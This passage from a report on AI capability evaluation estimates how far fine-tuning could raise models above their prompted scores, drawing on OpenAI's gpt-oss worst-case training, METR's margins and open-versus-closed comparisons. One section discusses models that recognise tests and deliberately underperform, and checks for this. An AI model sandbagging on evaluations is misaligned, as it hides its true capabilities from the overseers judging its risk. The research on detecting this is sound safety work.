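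The cybersecurity result suggests that, for a model with this much prior reinforcement learning, a prompted score can be close to what further training would reach. This evidence is limited because the 264 challenges did not include real undiscovered flaws, the tools were basic, and more pre-training on specialist text might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. On the cyber ranges, the model scored zero before and after training, so the scores do not show how close it was to succeeding.

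The comparisons with other models also do not measure each model's maximum capability. The team did not give the other open-weight models the same training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. It did not give o3 the domain training either. In biology it used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, and in cybersecurity it used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. These versions reasonably approximate what a user could get from o3 by prompting, but someone who stole o3 and trained it on the same data might get more.

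OpenAI did no special training for a third category in its safety framework, AI self-improvement. It tested the released model and the version without refusals, and argued that the elicitation gap was probably small because gpt-oss had already been trained on many software and research tasks. The cybersecurity result makes this plausible, but OpenAI measured the gap only for the other two categories.

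Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. To interpret such a decision, outsiders need to know which version of the model the developer tested. Scores from the released model, a version that no longer refuses, and a version trained on the task can support very different conclusions, as the Gryphon results show.

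### Adding a margin for improvements nobody has tested

An evaluator who cannot train a model can measure what it does now and add a margin for how much training might improve it. In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) tried to find out how large that margin should be. It built agents from several versions of GPT-4 and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, including fixing servers, writing programs and answering research questions.

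| Agent | Tasks solved, per cent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, with a few-shot demonstration in the prompt | 5 ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, with the same simple tools | 30 ± 6 |
| The same release, with METR's best tools and prompts | 38 ± 6 |

The last agent generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings. The extra 8 points could be due to chance. OpenAI's post-training, by comparison, had about the same effect as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best agent.

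The first two rows come close to the comparison needed to judge few-shot evaluation on multi-step tasks. A base model with a worked demonstration solved 5 per cent of the tasks, and the same model solved 30 per cent after the developer's own training. An evaluator with only the few-shot result would have badly underestimated GPT-4 as an agent. Part of the difference may come from a weak prompt, since METR spent only a day or two on it.

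The right margin therefore depends on how much training the model has already had. If 50 per cent on these tasks marked a dangerous level, a model that scored 38 would stay below it with an 8-point margin, at 46, but exceed it with a 25-point margin, at 63. The smaller margin might suit a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent, and the larger one a base model. Neither margin is precise. METR chose some tasks because a GPT-4 agent could already solve a few of them, which may exaggerate the gains. But it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, and it did not train the agent on human demonstrations, so the possible gains may be larger.

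For gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI measured part of the margin instead of estimating it. It trained the model for the two main risks and compared the result with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. This works better than a fixed margin because the gain from training can vary so much within one model. The gain was near zero on hacking challenges, but training raised the score from zero to above expert level on a biology test that the model had refused to answer. A developer still has to estimate some margin, because attackers may find better data or methods than it did.

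Outside evaluators of closed models cannot make that measurement in 2026, and METR's figures are too old to use instead because current reasoning models have had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 had, which may have used up some of the easy gains. Their best available evidence is the gain from training similar open-weight models.

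## Estimating the ceiling of a closed model from open ones

If the gain from few-shot to fine-tuned scores follows a clear pattern across open-weight models, a closed model may follow it too. An evaluator can then use that pattern to estimate the closed model's ceiling from its few-shot score.

### The procedure

1. Choose the task and the budget of data, compute and skill that the ceiling refers to.
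2. Give every model, open and closed, the same few-shot test, with the same number of examples, instructions, scoring rule and room for reasoning. Average over several selections and orders of examples.
3. Fine-tune each open model within the budget. Try several setups, choose between them on validation data, and score the best one on unseen items.
4. Fit a relation between the few-shot scores and the fine-tuned scores.
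5. Check the relation on models left out of the fit.
6. Put the closed model's few-shot score into the relation, and report a range as well as a single figure.

Careless fine-tuning would spoil the fit. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to assign patents to any of 14 categories, and varied only the format of its answers. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added categories, was 0.262 when it answered in single letters and 0.838 when it wrote a JSON list. They ran each version only once, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise. Someone who had tried only letters would have recorded a ceiling less than a third as high as the JSON score.

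When evaluators check the relation on held-out models, they should hold out whole families, and also the strongest models, because the closed model usually comes from another developer and is stronger than any model in the fit. Holding out one Qwen model at a time while keeping its close relatives would make the relation look more reliable than it is.

The relation between few-shot and fine-tuned scores also has to come from the task in question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 open-weight models on sorting Ukrainian news by topic and on predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. For the ten models that gave valid answers on both tasks, examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news but only 3.4 points on court cases. Some of the difference may come from cutting the legal examples to 300 characters, when the full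 texts typically ran to thousands. Even so, the amount that examples add to a few-shot score clearly varies by task, so a relation fitted on news could give badly wrong estimates for law.

### A worked estimate

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator has fitted

logit(C) = 0.6 + 0.9 logit(F),

where F is the few-shot score, C is the ceiling, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Logits keep the estimates between 0 and 100 per cent, which a straight line through the raw scores would not. The open models' ceilings scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits.

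The closed model scores 60 per cent with examples in its prompt. The logit of 0.6 is 0.41, so logit(C) is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.41, or 0.96, which converts back to 72 per cent. Two standard deviations either side give a rough 95 per cent range of 54 to 85 per cent. Apart from sampling noise, the evaluator can rule out values below 60 per cent, because the few-shot score is a lower bound on the ceiling.

Suppose post-training has made the closed model worse at using examples, lowering its few-shot score by 0.5 logits. Without that effect, it would have scored 71 per cent, and its estimated ceiling would be 80 per cent. If the developer has to add safeguards once the ceiling reaches 75 per cent, the correction changes whether it has to add them.

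| Few-shot score | Estimated ceiling | Estimated ceiling if the few-shot score is 0.5 logits too low |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34 | 45 |
| 40 | 56 | 66 |
| 60 | 72 | 80 |
| 80 | 86 | 91 |
| 90 | 93 | 95 |

A developer who relied only on the point estimate of 72 would be taking a large risk, even if the correction were unnecessary. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the ceiling is above 75 per cent is about two in five without the correction and about four in five with it.

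The range is also too narrow if the fit uses only a few models. With 12 open models, the evaluator has to allow for error in the fitted line itself, and this error grows the further the closed model's few-shot score is from the open models' average. If that score, in logits, were two standard deviations above the average, the range would widen to 47 to 88 per cent. This calculation still assumes that the same straight line continues beyond the models in the fit.

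### How close the open models are

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the frontier. On average, that date was four months earlier.

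The criterion favoured open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90 per cent range 7 to 11), which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

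Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Developers do not always release their best closed models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that the companies hosting open models for private tests could account for part of this difference, since a badly run copy scores lower. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

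The lag of four to six months applies to the best open models, and researchers have published few careful comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on those. The table gives Epoch's index for two closed models and four open ones.

| Model | Weights | ECI | Use in research on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 158.2 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 | – |
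| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 140.8 | OpenAI's worst-case training |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 119.5 | Zhang and colleagues' rankings |
| Llama 2 13B | Open | 105.3 | Snell and colleagues' programming test |

An evaluator who relied on published gaps would have to extrapolate across 17 to 53 points to reach GPT-5.5, instead of 8. Fine-tuning a model such as Kimi K2.6 would shorten the distance but takes far more hardware than most of these studies used.

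The index measures general ability, but the fit depends on the range of few-shot scores on the task itself. If some open models score 65 per cent and the closed model scores 60, the closed model is within the fitted range, however far apart the models are on the index. But the closed model may have reached 60 per cent in a different way, in which case it may gain less from training than the open models did.

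### Models that do worse with examples

Post-training is one reason models with equal few-shot scores may differ in capability. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The paper advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. It gave no figures for the degradation.

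Tests by others show that the effect of examples on R1 depends on the task. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about real-world situations made absurd, a later version of R1 got everything right without examples and 88 to 98 per cent right with them, depending on the rules of the situation. Because the score without examples was already perfect, this test could not have shown a benefit. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found a large benefit when R1 rated Amazon reviews on a five-level scale, with accuracy rising from 76.8 per cent without examples to 91.3 per cent with 30. The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention, and examples can show a model where they are.

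Few-shot examples can lower a model's scores on reasoning tasks. In *TEMPER* (2026), open instruction-tuned models averaged 80.9 per cent on GSM8K's school maths problems when told to reason without examples, and 74.9 per cent when the prompt included eight worked solutions. The paper suggests that the simple solutions led the models to reason in a simpler style than they otherwise would.

Converting these changes to logits makes them comparable with the correction of 0.5 in the worked estimate.

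| Model | Task | Without examples | With examples | Change in logits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Absurd situations, one set of rules | 89 | 67 | −1.4 | *Absurd World* |
| Instruction-tuned open models, average | School maths | 80.9 | 74.9 | −0.35 | *TEMPER* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ukrainian news | 58.3 | 55.9 | −0.1 | Ovcharov |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Patents, five classes | 78.5 | 82.3 | +0.2 | Yousefiramandi and Cooney |
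| GPT-5-nano | Patents, five classes | 58.3 | 67.5 | +0.4 | Yousefiramandi and Cooney |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Five-level review ratings | 76.8 | 91.3 | +1.2 | *Explainable Sentiment Analysis* |

A correction of 0.5 is therefore well within the range seen in practice, but knowing that a model reasons is not enough to choose the correction's size or even its direction. The small fall for Llama 3.3 was five news items out of 204 and could be chance. When Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but stopped that model from attending to them, it got seven more items right. This raised its accuracy to 59.3 per cent, slightly above its score without examples. The result suggests that the content of the examples had lowered accuracy, though the gain was small and the model was a compressed copy.

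Strong models may also gain less from examples in general. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an older generation of models on inferences from statements such as "birds fly". Examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25 per cent and Llama 2 Chat 7B's by 29 per cent. The best models' scores hardly changed, except for Claude 3 Opus's, which fell by 7 per cent. A relation fitted on models that benefit from examples may not hold for a model that doesn't.

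Adding more examples does not always improve results. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 models on algebra. Both the reasoning version and the ordinary one stopped improving at around ten examples and mostly got worse beyond 50. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that large numbers of worked solutions gave unstable results in ordinary models but helped models built for reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of what DeepSeek's warning suggests. It also found that the order of the solutions mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues had found that order mattered less in longer prompts when the examples were short and the task was sorting messages. Choosing the examples most similar to the new question worked well for sorting messages but failed on reasoning problems, because two similar questions may need different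 methods.

Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by defining F as each model's best score over a fixed set of prompts instead of a single few-shot score. The set includes prompts with zero, five and 50 examples, and with reasoning on and off where the service allows it. Evaluators have to run every open model in the fit on the same set. They should choose the best prompt on separate items to avoid inflating F.

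### Refusals, recognised tests and leaked questions

Refusals lower a few-shot score without revealing anything about ability. The fitted relation cannot be used when a model refuses every question, as gpt-oss did on the Gryphon biology questions, because the score is then zero and the logit of zero is minus infinity.

Partial refusals are easier to overlook. Suppose the closed model in the worked estimate refuses a quarter of the questions and answers 80 per cent of the rest correctly. Its score is still 60 per cent. If the refused questions are no harder than the others, the appropriate few-shot score is 80 per cent and the estimated ceiling is 86 instead of 72. If the model could have answered every refused question correctly, the estimate is 90. An evaluator should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers and report both ends of this range, or better, ask the developer for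 a version that does not refuse. The same applies to the open models, because if they refused questions before fine-tuning but not afterwards, part of the fitted gap comes from removing refusals.

If a closed model recognises a test and holds back, a relation fitted on open models that don't hold back would also give too low a ceiling. Adding examples may not help, as with Taylor and colleagues' locked model Cedar. Few-shot prompts may even make the problem worse, because a row of solved problems followed by an unsolved one looks much more like a test than most of what customers send. One check is to present the same items as ordinary work, for example by putting the council's messages in a half-finished spreadsheet and asking the model to complete it. A higher score on the disguised version would be a reason to use that score and to suspect that the model holds back on tests. Equal scores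 are only weak reassurance, since the model might recognise both versions as tests, or neither.

Leaked test questions can bias the estimate in either direction. If the closed model saw the questions in pre-training, its few-shot score is too high, and so is the estimate of what it could do on new problems. If the open models saw them, the estimate may be too low. An open model that scores 60 per cent partly from memory is worse at the task than its score suggests, and it may gain less from training on other examples than a model that scored 60 per cent without having seen the questions. The evaluator would then fit too small a gap between few-shot and fine-tuned scores, and underestimate the ceiling of a closed model that had not seen the questions. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers work harder at public benchmarks, which makes this second error a real possibility. Training on similar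 tasks, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish from leakage, could have the same effect. New, unpublished questions remove the leakage but not the effect of training on similar tasks.

### GPT-6.1-Terra and a map made of fruit

Recent closed models can still gain a lot from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on a task that requires working out a hidden map.

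Each square of a four-by-four grid is labelled with a fruit. The model does not see the grid, only a list of 48 to 80 fruits from a random walk that moves one square at a time, so consecutive fruits in the list are neighbours on the grid. Six pairs then show a move of two squares in one direction, such as lime to cucumber, and the model has to apply the same move to a new starting fruit. Each example in the prompt is a complete solved problem with the fruits in different places, so copying an earlier answer does not work.

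GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with 32 examples. The team switched its reasoning off and limited its answers to 16 tokens, so it had no room to write out the map. Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its lowest listed reasoning setting, and Qwen3.7-Plus showed the same trend.

Part of the gain came from a shortcut. On the four-by-four grid, the six pairs and the starting point use up 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. A model that learned this from the examples could guess correctly a third of the time. To test for this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which removed the information about neighbours but still allowed elimination. Accuracy hardly fell for small Qwen3 models, but the closed models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the map.

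In the Qwen3 models, the team also trained a linear probe to identify which fruits were neighbours from the model's internal activations. The probe worked about equally well whether the prompt contained no examples or 32. The examples made the model more likely to use its internal map of the fruits but did not improve the map. This is elicitation in the sense used here, though the team could not check it in the closed models.

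An evaluator who had tested GPT-6.1-Terra on one or two examples would have underestimated it. The model scored above 80 per cent, so further training could add fewer than 20 points on this task, a firmer limit than any fitted relation would give. The limit doesn't apply to harder tasks, and nobody fine-tuned the model to see how many of those points training would add, though letting it reason might add most of them.

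### Claude Opus 4.6 against a small fine-tuned model

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared prompted closed models with fine-tuned open ones on two patent classification tests. The first uses 400 patents from their own company's data, each belonging to one of five classes. The second uses 533 patents from a public collection, each of which may belong to several of 14 categories. They prompted the closed models with no examples, with five examples, and with no examples but an instruction to reason briefly first.

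| Model | Method | Five classes | Fourteen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No examples | 0.785 | 0.694 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Five examples | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Brief reasoning | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5 | Five examples | 0.807 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | Five examples | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned to write the answer | 0.82 | 0.81 |
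| Llama-3.2-3B, base | Fine-tuned with a classifier on top | 0.860 | 0.785 |

All four closed models scored higher with five examples than with none on both tests, while brief reasoning did worse than no examples in seven of the eight cases. (The paper calls its OpenAI models GPT-5, but the names of the services it used suggest they were GPT-5.4.) DeepSeek's warning about examples therefore does not apply to these models when they sort documents into a fixed scheme.

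Claude Opus 4.6, given five examples, scored 3.7 points below the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama on the first test and 3.3 points below it on the second. Both margins are uncertain because a score near 82 per cent on 400 items has a standard error of about 2 points, and because Llama's results varied between runs. A repeat of the same setup scored 0.873 and 0.858, which would put Claude 5.0 and 10.6 points behind, and some training runs failed altogether.

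The comparison gives a lower bound on Claude's ceiling if we assume that a much stronger model would do no worse than the small one when trained on the same data with at least as much care. Claude's ceiling on the first test would then be at least about 0.86, and its elicitation gap at least 3.7 points. Calculating this bound doesn't require a fitted relation or training Claude, which nobody outside Anthropic can do.

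The assumption is plausible for the best of many runs but not for any particular run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.77 on the first test with one LoRA setting, well below the 3-billion version, and 0.85 with another. Post-training can also matter. With a classifier on top, the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Llama scored 0.60, compared with 0.82 for the base version, but the instruction-tuned version reached 0.80 when trained to write out its answers. The bound also assumes that whoever tunes the model can add a classifier to its internal activations. Someone with stolen weights could do this, but a customer of a tuning service usually could not.

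Results from open models suggest that Claude's ceiling is not far above 0.86. Ten open models, from 270 million to 21 billion parameters, all scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on the first test when trained to write their answers. Since an 80-fold increase in size made so little difference, the limit probably comes from the training data or from patents that people would disagree on how to classify. If so, Claude's five-shot score is fairly close to its ceiling.

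The same results show that a general relation can fail badly. From the small Llama's five-shot score of 15 per cent, the invented formula would predict a ceiling of 28 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the score to 82 per cent, more than six of the formula's standard deviations above that prediction. The five-shot score was no better than chance, since guessing among five classes gives about 20 per cent.

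Five examples are also very few. Bertsch and colleagues saw large gains from hundreds of examples on similar sorting tasks, so a prompt with more examples might let Claude match the fine-tuned Llama without any training.

### How to test the method

The procedure's predictions can best be tested when a developer releases a closed model and later lets customers fine-tune it, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about six weeks after general release. Before fine-tuning becomes available, evaluators would choose, say, 20 tasks, measure the model's few-shot scores, use open models to estimate a ceiling and a 95 per cent range for each task, and publish the estimates. They would later fine-tune the model within the stated budget and count how many results fell outside the ranges.

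If the ranges are right, about one result in 20 should fall outside them. Five or more out of 20 would happen by chance only about once in 400 tests, if the errors on different tasks are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a closed model that is bad at using examples would score too low on many tasks at once. The test therefore needs several closed models as well as many tasks.

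If a model trained through a tuning service scores above the predicted range, the method underestimated the ceiling, which is the dangerous mistake. A score below the range is harder to interpret, because the estimate could have been too high or the service could have trained the model poorly. Developers could settle such cases by running the training themselves, with full access to the weights, and publishing the results.

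Part of the test can be run on open models alone. Evaluators could fit the relation on open models up to the level of gpt-oss-120b, predict the ceiling of Kimi K2.6 from its few-shot scores, and then fine-tune Kimi K2.6 to check the prediction. Those two models are 11 points apart on Epoch's index, somewhat more than the 8 points that separated the best open and closed models in early 2026. A wrong prediction would be strong evidence against using the method on closed models. An accurate one would show that the relation can extend to a stronger model, but a closed model's refusals, post-training or behaviour under test might still break it.
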